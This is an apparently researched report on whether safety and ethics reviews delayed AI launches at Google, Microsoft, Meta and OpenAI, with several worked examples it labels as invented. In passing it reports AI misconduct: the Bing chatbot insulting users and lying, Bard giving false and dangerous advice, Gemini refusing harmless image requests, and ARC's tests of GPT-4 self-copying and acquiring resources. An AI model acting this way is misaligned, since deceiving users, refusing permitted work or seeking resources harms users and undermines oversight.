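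Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI research team until December 2020, said the people who warned about harms never had much power. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she said in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. In her view, Google moved slowly because it had no business reason strong enough to justify risking its reputation.

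Two employees told Insurance Journal that even in 2023, ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The main exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and sensitive research such as work on biometrics or children. Some teams requested reviews that weren't required. LaMDA had 11 reviews by Google's count, but the company has not published the reviewers' recommendations.

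A weaker version of the critics' claim could still be true. Reviewers may have advised against a release each time, and executives may have followed their advice until late 2022. Advice that executives always follow delays a product as much as a veto does. However, executives can stop following it at any time, as they did in March 2023.

### Red tape and departures

Engineers could also find it hard to get access to Google's most advanced models before the code red, a former employee told Insurance Journal. They often tried out ideas on other companies' models first, then looked for a way to get the ideas through Google's bureaucracy. Product and engineering staff tended to mention Google's public commitment to ethics when they explained why the company was slow to market.

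An engineer who can't try a model is unlikely to propose a product based on it. But the former employee didn't say who restricted access, and a company may restrict it for reasons other than safety, such as secrecy or a shortage of computers.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that employees had also sent memos for years proposing to add chat to Google's search engine. Some resented the AI safety process because they felt Google never released its best technology, for fear of bad publicity if, for example, a model showed bias. On this account, the process mainly protected Google from embarrassment, so it would have been useful to the company whether or not it made anyone safer.

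Former Google researchers founded several language-model start-ups in those years, including Character, Cohere, Adept, Inflection AI and Inworld AI. David Ha, who had recently left Google's AI research unit, warned that if Google did not start releasing products, people would remember it for training a generation of engineers who deployed the technology elsewhere. Shazeer later said that he and De Freitas had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

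People who leave to found companies also have other motives, such as money. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said large companies mostly use AI to improve the businesses they already have, a reason unrelated to reviewers. But the complaints from De Freitas and Shazeer are specific and consistent, and they began before either man had a start-up to promote. Holding LaMDA back led to Google losing both men, a harm that can't be seen in a launch schedule.

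### Why executives held back

The US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over its dominance in search, and the case went to trial in September 2023. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reported that both sides accepted that Google had held back its chatbot technology, but they gave different reasons. Prabhakar Raghavan, Google's head of search, testified that it was "not quite yet responsible" to release it because of concerns about factual accuracy and toxic language. The Justice Department argued that Google had feared losing its search monopoly.

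Both sides had a stake in how the delay was explained. The government had to show harm to consumers to win, and deliberately delaying better technology would count as harm. Google needed an innocent reason for the same delay.

Raghavan's concern about accuracy was well founded. Systems built on LaMDA had recommended restaurants that did not exist, and shortly before Bard's launch, one employee who tested it called it "a pathological liar". Others reported that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and that its scuba diving advice could kill someone. Executives had previously treated such errors as disqualifying, but Google launched Bard anyway in March 2023, so factual errors alone can't explain the earlier refusals.

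Fear for the brand explains more, because it applies even to a small demonstration. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot, Tay, and withdrew it in less than a day after users got it to praise Hitler. Google had embarrassed itself in 2015, when its photo service labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as gorillas. In November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google, said the company did not want to let people generate material in bulk without controls. He didn't think it would be responsible for Google to lead the way, Fortune (2023) reported.

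The search business gave executives further reasons for caution. A single answer leaves much less room for advertisements than a page of links. Google could also be liable if its own answers were harmful or plagiarised, and publishers might object if it used their pages to answer questions without sending them readers. Cost was another concern. John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary keyword search.

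These commercial reasons best explain why Google held back chat from its search engine and from the Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. They do not explain well why it refused a demonstration to a few outside researchers, which would have cost little and replaced no advertisements. Concern about safety, fairness and bad publicity more plausibly explains that refusal.

The lack of a competitor best explains why Google held its chatbot back until after ChatGPT appeared. Nothing published suggests that the technology became safe in the 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release, but Google had more to lose by waiting once it had a competitor.

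Example (invented):

Holding a chatbot back lowers the probability of a scandal by ten percentage points. The scandal would cost the company $1 billion, so holding the chatbot back is worth $100 million.

With no rival on the market, each week of delay costs the company $0.5 million, so it can wait up to 200 weeks before the delay costs more than it saves. Once a rival releases a chatbot, each week costs $20 million, and the company should wait no more than five weeks.

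Executives who cared only about the company's money would have first held the chatbot back and then hurried it out, even if the reviewers' opinion of it stayed the same. Gebru's account fits this explanation well. So does Google's statement from early 2023 that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products and that, with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted to give Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect.

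Google co-founder Sergey Brin said at Stanford University in December 2025 that the company "messed up" by not taking the transformer seriously enough and not investing in the computing power to scale it up (Stanford eCorner, *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)*, 2025). He said Google was also "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (quoted in Search Engine Land, *Sergey Brin*).

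Brin had left his daily role in 2019, so he was mostly describing decisions that other people made. But he is an unlikely defender of safety reviewers, and he blamed fear and underinvestment rather than them. The underinvestment also matters to the delay formula, because a company without enough computers could not have served a chatbot to the whole world in 2020 even if every reviewer had approved it.

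### Gebru and Mitchell

Margaret Mitchell co-led the Ethical AI team with Gebru. Google forced out both women within three months, Gebru in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021. Gebru said the company fired her because she refused to retract a research paper on the risks of large language models and then complained about it in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research wasn't rigorous enough. It said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security policies.

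Two of the best-known critics of language models inside Google could not protect their jobs. Gebru lost hers in a dispute over a paper, which threatened the company's plans far less directly than a veto on a launch would have. The two worked on a research team with no authority over launches, so their dismissals don't show what happens to a reviewer who blocks a product.

The dates also make it hard to blame the ethics team's two leaders for the delay. Google kept LaMDA from the general public for two years after Mitchell left, and executives turned down De Freitas and Shazeer during that time. If the two leaders had been the main obstacle, Google would probably have released LaMDA once they were gone.

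They may have contributed indirectly, however. Fox Business reported that years of public controversy over AI, including arguments about bias and accuracy, had left executives wary of releasing the technology to the public. Staff with no say over a launch can still make executives fear bad press. That kind of influence is hard to direct, and Gebru's case suggests it doesn't do much for a career.

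After the dismissals, Google reorganised its responsible-AI work under Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, and in May 2021 promised to double the number of staff working on AI ethics. Conditions remained difficult. One former employee who had asked to work on fairness in machine learning said that managers saw it as a distraction from "real work" and discouraged it so often that it affected the employee's performance review. In January 2023, when Google laid off about 12,000 people, the responsible-AI team lost at least three members, including its head of governance and programmes.

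Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher who later joined Gebru's institute, said ethics staff were hired to say when something wasn't ready for the public, "and so you are slowing down the process". She also called the period after the dismissals "a scary time", and the staff who remained wondered how to do this work without risking their jobs.

### Faster reviews for Bard

After ChatGPT appeared, Pichai set out to speed up approvals. A slide presentation seen by the New York Times described a fast track called the "Green Lane". Google pushed its fairness and ethics reviewers to approve new AI products more quickly. It also planned to let development teams do some of their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

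In the slides, Google gave priority to getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation for a planned demonstration of chat in search. It set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to limit hateful, dangerous or false output but did not aim to prevent it. Google had reason to be careful, because its own analysis found that its tools were worse than OpenAI's at spotting hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content.

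The Green Lane is the best evidence in this case that review was slowing releases, because a company has little reason to build a fast track around a step that adds no delay. It is equally good evidence that executives could shorten the reviews once they wanted to, and that they had apparently not wanted to enough in the previous three years.

Managers on the Bard team told staff to work at "Bard speed". Legal reviews of new features could start and end within a day, and a feature that might once have taken a quarter took a week, according to Victor in *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*. The saving of about 12 weeks per feature can't all be credited to lighter review, because the quarter also included planning, coding and waiting for other teams, and Google had made Bard one of its most important projects.

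Google's leaders also decided to call the new products "experiments", hoping the public would forgive their faults. Employees said managers told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of the generative AI tools in development or try to kill them.

In February 2023 an employee posted a note in an internal group that read, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw it, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple facts.

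In March, reviewers under Jen Gennai, the head of AI governance, found that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai said the decision to overrule them was not hers alone. By her account, she added to their list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business. They approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. An unnamed former employee alleged in Fox Business' *Former Google employee* that Gennai edited the reviewers' responses before sending the product to leadership. The two accounts conflict over whether the senior leaders saw the original warning, but in both, the reviewers objected and could not stop the launch.

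Some employees thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors, and they may have been right. A reviewer who says a product could cause harm has not shown that the harm outweighs the product's usefulness, and the delay formula can't be used to show that either.

### The image feature that Google had to withdraw

A year later, Google launched a feature too early and had to withdraw part of it. On 1 February 2024 it added image generation to its chatbot, which it was about to rename Gemini. Users soon found that the chatbot put people of various races into historical scenes where this was inaccurate, such as German soldiers in 1943. Google stopped it from generating images of people on 22 February.

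Raghavan explained the fault in a blog post the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests. Safeguards against bias had caused the problem, so their critics have a fair point here. But testers trying to make the feature fail could have found the fault before the launch by requesting a few historical scenes.

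Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research division, said on 26 February that he hoped to bring the feature back within a few weeks. Google announced its return on 28 August, almost 27 weeks after withdrawing it, beginning with paying subscribers who used it in English. Users of the free version waited longer.

To find out how much time Google lost by launching early, we need to know how long the repair would have taken if Google had found the fault before launch.

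Example (the repair time is invented):

If testers had found the fault just before 1 February and engineers had needed six weeks to repair it, the feature would have come out on 14 March and stayed available. By 28 August, users would have had it for almost 24 weeks. They actually had it for three weeks, so the early launch left them with about 21 fewer weeks of use.

If the repair would have taken 27 weeks in any case, the early launch did not reduce users' time with the feature. Repairing it first would have given them three weeks in August instead of three weeks in February. If the repair could have been shorter, repairing it first would have given them more time with it.

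The repair time is not public, but there is some reason to think it was shorter than 27 weeks. After a public failure, a company is likely to set a higher standard for relaunching, because a second failure would look worse. Hassabis's estimate of a few weeks also suggests that Google at first thought the technical problem was small. However, engineers often underestimate repairs, and Google brought the feature back in August with a new image model, Imagen 3, which it may have needed for the repair.

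The image feature came out on time in February but was then unavailable for half a year. A critic who counts only the weeks that review adds before a launch leaves out this lost time.

### The "nanny products" memo

In early 2024 Google also split up its Responsible Innovation team, the group under Gennai that had reviewed projects against the AI principles. Splitting the team could have made reviews quicker by placing reviewers closer to the products, or weaker by removing their shared leadership, but the split alone doesn't show which happened.

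A year later, in a memo dated February 2025 (Fortune, 2025), Brin urged staff working on Gemini to speed up and recommended a 60-hour week. He also objected to excessive caution, writing that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" (a punt is an answer that avoids the question). He wrote that Google should "trust our users" and could not keep building "nanny products", according to PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks*.

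Brin's memo supports only the part of the bear-caging critique about usefulness. He complained about how released products treated their users. A chatbot can launch on time and still refuse too many harmless requests, as the image feature did. He didn't say that reviewers had delayed a launch or built careers by doing so.

Brin's authority was also less clear than the headlines suggested. He wrote to a small group of AI researchers at Google DeepMind, which Hassabis ran. The Verge pointed out that Brin's only formal role at the company was a seat on the board. Even so, researchers who receive such a note from a founder know what he wants, and a safety engineer who wants to add another filter would have to take that into account.

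### A model without its card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but did not publish a model card with it. The company had promised such reports at a White House meeting in July 2023 and made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 2 April a spokesperson said the card was "forthcoming", but it still hadn't appeared a week later, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

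The spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before releasing it. This could be true despite the missing card, because a company can finish its tests and still be writing them up, but outsiders could not check. Google did not answer when the reporters asked whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes that test AI systems.

The episode shows that Google did not treat the card as a condition of release. If it had, and the card had taken just as long to write, the model would have come out about three weeks later. Instead, the public used a powerful model for those three weeks without a report on its risks. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, said that nobody would accept a car or a plane if it were sold first and its safety looked into later.

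Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, reached the opposite conclusion from the bear-caging critique. He argued that if companies can't keep even their voluntary promises to report on safety, they are releasing models too quickly. That doesn't necessarily follow, since a late report may only mean that too few people were writing it. But if safety staff controlled a company, it would be odd for the company to leave out the document they most wanted to publish.

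### Google's own account

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes a more orderly system. Before a launch, Google evaluates a wide range of risks and decides whether it needs more safeguards. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum then approves model releases. The applications Google builds on those models go through a separate process of central expert risk reviews and several other forums.

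A forum that approves releases can presumably also refuse them, so Google may now have something close to a formal veto. The description of the forum doesn't include its membership or how often it has refused or postponed a model. The critics' case would be much stronger if the members were safety staff than if they were executives who also want the launch.

The AGI Futures Council, the highest body Google describes, consists of senior managers and Alphabet board members. It makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities, but Google doesn't say the council approves launches.

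Google also describes a deliberate delay. It says it expands models and products worldwide in phases to give staff enough time to consider safety in each language and region.

Google's testing has grown since Bard. In 2025 one of its red teams, which looks for harmful content, completed more than 350 exercises on text, images, audio, video and agents. For its Gemini 3 model, Google used outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, and gave the British government's AI Security Institute early access. None of this shows whether testing delayed a release.

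Google's releases can also be late for reasons unrelated to review, so a missed date alone doesn't show that safety staff caused the delay. In July 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro, then Google's most powerful model in development, was months behind schedule. Half a dozen current and former Google DeepMind employees said poor morale was contributing to delayed releases, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). United Daily News reported that Google had shelved the model by October.

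### Moving the responsibility team

In late August 2026, Google was preparing to move about 90 people who assess the risks and social effects of AI from Google DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy, the following week. Their work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarised the plan from a Wall Street Journal report. Searches found no later confirmation that the move went ahead.

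Some of the 90 feared that they would become less independent and less able to see what Gemini's developers were doing. Several asked to transfer to research teams staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused. Google said that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on models and products.

The requests to transfer are consistent with the critique, because staff who could advance by blocking launches would have good reason to stay near them. The requests are equally consistent with researchers wanting to see the model they are supposed to test. The refusals are more informative, because they show that these staff could not even choose which part of the company they worked in.

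The move could also make reviews start later, because reviewers who work far from the developers tend not to hear about a product as early. If that holds up releases, engineers will have a new delay to complain about, caused by a decision from Google's management.

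## Microsoft and Meta: review teams cut and review automated

If safety review slows releases, a company should release products sooner after it cuts its review team or automates its reviews. Microsoft closed a responsible-AI team in March 2023, while it was rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products. Meta began automating most of its risk reviews in 2025. Both are rough tests, because each company was changing other things at the same time.

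### Microsoft's ethics and society team

The team's job was to turn Microsoft's AI principles into advice product designers could use. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* cites a former employee who said colleagues would read the principles and not know how they applied. The team showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed. It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do.

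At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and transferred most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, told the team the reason was heavy pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He said the team was not going away, and that more of its work would move into the product teams. On 6 March 2023 the remaining staff learned on a call that Microsoft was eliminating the team, as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees.

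In the remarks Platformer quotes, Montgomery didn't accuse the team of holding up a launch. Team members said they generally tried to support product development. Their managers lost interest in long-term questions once the company wanted to ship AI tools faster than its rivals.

The team could advise but had no veto, as a dispute over Bing Image Creator shows. In 2022 the team wrote a memo about the tool, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In tests, a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The researchers proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for the name. Employees said Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool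 before the launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements can be true, since the company could have made other changes.

Image Creator and Microsoft's new chatbot both came out while the team still existed, the chatbot a month before the closure, so closing the team can't have saved much waiting time. Microsoft had also just gained access to much better models, which is a simpler explanation for the faster launches than the October cut, although a critic could argue that the cut let the chatbot launch sooner.

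Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to hurry. It told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion of revenue a year, or about $38 million a week. Gaining one point three weeks late would therefore cost it roughly $115 million in revenue. Executives who believe that figure will push for speed regardless of their opinion of the ethics staff.

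Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and Platformer counted three groups still working on AI's risks. Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles, in that office and on product teams. The former employees complained that product teams couldn't apply the rules without help. If they were right, the closure mainly affected how well Microsoft designed its products, which launch dates don't measure.

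### The Bing chatbot and the test in India

Microsoft released its Bing search chatbot in February 2023. OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the release, according to Business Today (2023), citing a Wall Street Journal report. The chatbot soon insulted users, lied, sulked and claimed to know who its enemies were.

Microsoft first tried to fix Bing Chat by limiting conversations to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. This worked quickly because the chatbot tended to misbehave in long conversations, but it also made the chatbot much less useful. Business Today reported that it took several months of extensive work before users could again have long conversations without outbursts, and that the chatbot still often gave wrong answers.

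Some of these faults had appeared earlier, when Microsoft tested the chatbot in India. Testers there were describing similar behaviour on the company's own question-and-answer forum by late November 2022, which Futurism noted was more than two months before the launch. The product team could have used that time for repairs, but it's not clear whether anyone read the complaints and acted on them.

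Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes date from 2021. Microsoft said the two companies had defined capability thresholds, and that a model reaching one would trigger a review before its first release or use in a product. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that the India test used GPT-4, then unreleased, and had bypassed this board. OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance, according to Madhyamam's summary of the magazine's investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

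Microsoft at first didn't disclose that it had tested the chatbot in India or what it had learned there, which Semafor criticised as falling short of the company's own principle of transparency. After Futurism published its story, a spokesperson seemed to confirm the test, but this didn't settle whether the board had approved it. Microsoft has said that GPT-4 went through the joint review, which is compatible with the New Yorker's report if the review took place after the India test and before the wider release.

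If the New Yorker is right, the board had a formal veto, but one of its two members could ignore it. A critic who counts review boards would overestimate how much they can delay releases.

The launch also gives the critic a good argument. Microsoft kept a limited version of the chatbot available during the months of repair, whereas Google's image feature could not produce pictures of people for half a year. By March 2023 Bing had 100 million daily users, a third of them new since the relaunch. A company might reasonably accept insults and wrong answers in an early version, but the same reasoning would be much harder to defend for a model that could help somebody make a weapon.

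### More reviews, with no dates

Microsoft has continued to review its AI products. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), it carried out pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 48 a week.

More than 450 other cases went to its Sensitive Uses programme in the same year. A product goes there if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

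- have serious consequences for a person's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to healthcare;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict human rights, for instance through cameras that discourage public assembly.

The programme has handled over 1,900 cases since 2019, and almost a quarter of them arrived in the latest year. About 30 per cent of that year's cases involved products built for particular customers, and slightly more involved agents.

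These figures count work done. Microsoft's account of the reviews doesn't include the number of refusals or the average duration, so nobody can calculate a delay from these counts. The best evidence on outcomes is older and vague. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the company said it had declined to build and deploy some AI applications.

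Two examples in the 2026 document are more informative. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, needed a Sensitive Uses review. Microsoft released it to an early-access group in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June, so most customers waited two to three months longer than the first users. Microsoft used the time to collect feedback and check that its safeguards worked. Much of that is ordinary product development, so the review accounts for only part of the wait.

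In the second example, a safety measure made the model less useful. While testing the image model MAI-Image-1, the developers found that it sometimes drew children unprompted, for example when asked for "people jumping on a trampoline". They made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. Sergey Brin complained about this kind of loss of usefulness at Google.

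Microsoft has tried to make its reviews quicker as well. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then sends them the requirements that apply to it. A Responsible AI Council led by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott oversees the reviewers. Scott was one of the two executives behind the pressure for speed that Montgomery described in 2022. An executive in both roles can weigh the harm of a delay against the risk of a launch, but he has little to gain from blocking products.

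### Why Meta has to review its products

Meta is legally required to do part of its review. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the company, then called Facebook, of deceiving users about their control over their personal information. The company had already been under an FTC order since 2012. To settle, it paid $5 billion and accepted a new 20-year order (FTC, 2019).

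The order requires Meta to conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it. Meta must document its decisions and produce a quarterly report on the reviews. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the compliance officers must separately certify that Meta is following the order, and a false certification exposes them to personal penalties. Only an independent committee of the board can remove the compliance officers.

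Such protection is unusual. The chief executive can't dismiss the people in charge of the privacy programme, whereas many of the ethics workers in the interview studies feared for their jobs if they annoyed a product team. But the protection covers only a few senior officers, not the staff who do most of the reviews.

Before the automation, a group of privacy experts from different parts of the company assessed each project and decided what had to change before launch. According to Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, which describes the programme in 2024, disputes with the product team went to product and policy leaders and finally to the chief executive. Reviewers could therefore hold a product during a dispute, but Zuckerberg made the final decision.

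Meta reviewed an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month in this way. Product teams also spent six to eight weeks twice a year planning their privacy work. That is 12 to 16 weeks a year, but teams can plan while they do other work, so the planning did not necessarily delay releases by that long. Meta also made privacy a core part of its engineers' performance evaluations, which gives engineers some reason to cooperate with reviewers.

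### The questionnaire and its instant decision

In May 2025 NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments, as Fortune (2025) summarised. Under the new process:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. Software returns an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them before launch.
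3. People review the project if the software flags a problem or the existing rules don't cover it.

The documents also mentioned possible automation in AI safety, child safety, and the handling of violent content and misinformation, according to EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*. Products in the European Union would keep a separate process. EMARKETER also cited a report in The Information that privacy teams might lose authority over decisions to delay launches. This is some of the clearest evidence from either company for the critics' view, because it implies that reviewers at Meta could delay launches and that somebody there wanted to reduce that authority.

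A former Meta executive objected that the plan meant "creating higher risks" (TechRepublic, *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*). One weakness is that the product team answers the questions, and it wants to launch. Even an honest team can't report a misuse it hasn't thought of, and thinking of misuses was a large part of the reviewers' job.

Katie Harbath, who used to work on public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need to use more AI, because people can only do so much in a given time. She added that people still need to check the AI systems.

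*Meta's risk evolution* (Fennessy and Sherman, 2025) is a video interview from June in which Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, discussed the plan with Caitlin Fennessy of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. According to the IAPP, Sherman complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision.

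The two positions are closer than they sound. Sherman describes a process in which people write the rules in advance, such as how a product must delete data, and software applies them to each project. People decide once for a whole class of products, without reconsidering the decision for each one. Meta also said it was automating only low-risk decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. How reassuring this is depends on who decides that a project is low-risk and how often they get it wrong.

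### After the automation

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff that automated reviews had given "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", as quoted in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Software would review low-risk updates, with people auditing the results later, and people would still review new or high-risk products. Meta's layoffs that week extended beyond its reviewers to 600 people in Superintelligence Labs, its AI division, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*.

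Automation of review was well advanced by March 2026. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, described a programme in which AI usually does a first pass and experts check its work. He wanted manual review to become "the fallback". The software scans product proposals and code during development, so teams learn of problems before testing. This could shorten delays more than a faster final check would.

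Protti said reviews had become faster but did not say by how much. The only time he mentioned was the hours experts often used to spend collecting information and filling in forms before a review could begin. Eliminating that work saves a lot of staff time across tens of thousands of reviews a year, but it brings a single launch forward by only hours, or not at all if the engineers are still working on the product.

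Meta's *Privacy progress update*, a later edition of its privacy report, gives an average of 1,800 reviews a month, about 29 per cent more than before. The later figure covers a broader "risk review" that includes privacy review, so part of the increase may come from a change in what Meta counts. Meta had also begun to automate reviews before NPR's report, by reusing its decisions on similar projects. Even a real increase would show only that the system handles more products, each of which could still take as long as before.

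Automating 90 per cent of reviews also doesn't remove 90 per cent of the delay.

Example (invented):

A company reviews 100 products. Ninety are routine and wait two days each for approval, or 180 days in all. The other ten are new and complicated and wait 15 days each, which adds 150 days and brings the total to 330.

Software now approves the routine products immediately, and the total wait falls by 55 per cent to 150 days. The company then lays off so many reviewers that each complicated product waits 30 days. This raises the total to 300 days and erases nearly all of the saving.

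Nobody outside Meta knows which of these outcomes is closer to what happened. Meta says it sends critical decisions about new products, including some AI products, to senior specialists and then turns their decisions into rules for later projects. If that works, the software can handle more cases each year, and the specialists should have more time for the rest. But the products that matter most in the argument about AI safety still have to wait for a person to review them.

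### The delayed Muse model

In September 2026, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of those products, a model in its Muse family, over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He spoke three days after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and he implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

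A company that had automated most of its reviews and cut its risk staff still held back a major model. This would be expected if automation speeds up small updates but doesn't affect the hardest cases. It also suggests that safety problems can delay a launch even when a company's executives want less review.

Zuckerberg's statement calls for some caution because it was useful to him. An executive who opposes a coordinated slowdown can cite his own company's delay as proof that companies already stop when they should.

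### Surveys of ordinary software teams

Neither company offers data comparing releases with and without review. The best available figures come from ordinary software development. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that Google bought in 2018, has surveyed software workers about their methods and results since 2014.

Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported the early results in their book *Accelerate* (2018), based on more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organisations. They asked how teams got approval to change software already in use. Some teams needed permission from an outside body, such as a manager or a change advisory board (a committee that approves changes). Others relied on a colleague's review or had no approval process.

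Teams that needed outside approval for every change took longer to put new code into use, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. Teams that needed outside approval only for high-risk changes performed neither better nor worse than the rest. Meta says it has adopted a similar arrangement.

In *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, a survey of about 1,000 people, Forsgren and colleagues found that respondents whose organisations had a formal outside approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. That group took between one and six months to get a code change into use, while the best group took less than a day. The researchers again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures.

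These results are better evidence for the critics' second claim, that review delays releases, than anything published about Microsoft or Meta. But they are correlations from surveys in which the same person described both the process and its results. An organisation may also set up a board because its software is risky or has failed before, which could hide a real benefit of the board.

Example (invented):

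A bank's payment system is hard to change safely. With a board, 10 per cent of changes fail, and without one, 15 per cent would. A shop's website is simpler and has no board, and 10 per cent of its changes fail.

A researcher who surveyed both would find the same failure rate and conclude that the board makes no difference, even though it prevents a third of the bank's failures.

There is further reason for doubt when the product is an AI model. The software teams surveyed mostly make small changes that they can reverse within hours, and they find out quickly when something breaks. An AI developer releases a major model a few times a year. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights people have already downloaded.

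DORA's failure rate counts changes that damage a service and need repair, so a chatbot that gives a user dangerous instructions may not count as a failure. A change advisory board also often judges a description of the change, while a safety team tests the model itself.

The findings therefore apply best to routine updates, such as a new button or a small change to a feed, which make up much of what Meta reviews each month. Waiting for a committee probably delays these updates and prevents few problems. The findings are a poor guide to how long Meta should have held back Muse.

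## OpenAI, 2023 to 2025: shorter tests and a few delays

Microsoft and Meta have published how many reviews they carry out, but not how long the reviews take. Rough durations are available for three OpenAI launches. The company reported six months of safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Staff squeezed GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests into one week before its launch in May 2024, and some testers had only days to test o3 before its launch in April 2025. Over the same period OpenAI postponed two products and gave safety as a reason both times.

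### GPT-4's six months

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023), the company spent six of those months making the model "safer and more aligned". A critic could conclude that safety review delayed a finished product by half a year.

But the model still needed work in August 2022. Developers train a model like GPT-4 in two stages. In the first, it learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In the second, called fine-tuning, they train it on people's judgments of its answers, so that it does what users ask. "Finished training" seems to refer to the first stage. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that even the experts looking for the model's faults found it hard to work with before fine-tuning.

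Several kinds of work went on between August and March:

- OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and law. They tested early versions, engineers changed the model, and the experts tested it again.
- Engineers trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and to invent fewer facts. On one internal measure of avoiding invented facts, the launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5, the previous model.
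- OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and used feedback from its users to improve GPT-4.
- The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire money or computers without human help. The versions it tested could not.

Some of this work was review and some was ordinary product development. Much of the fine-tuning was both, because a model that invents fewer facts is safer and also sells better. Fortune (2023) described the six months as fine-tuning "for safety and ease-of-use". In the delay formula, the work on ease of use counts toward T, not the review.

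The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March used feedback from ChatGPT, which OpenAI can't have collected before 30 November. Review therefore delayed that version by at most about 15 weeks. OpenAI could perhaps have released a cruder GPT-4 earlier, like the one Microsoft reportedly tested in India.

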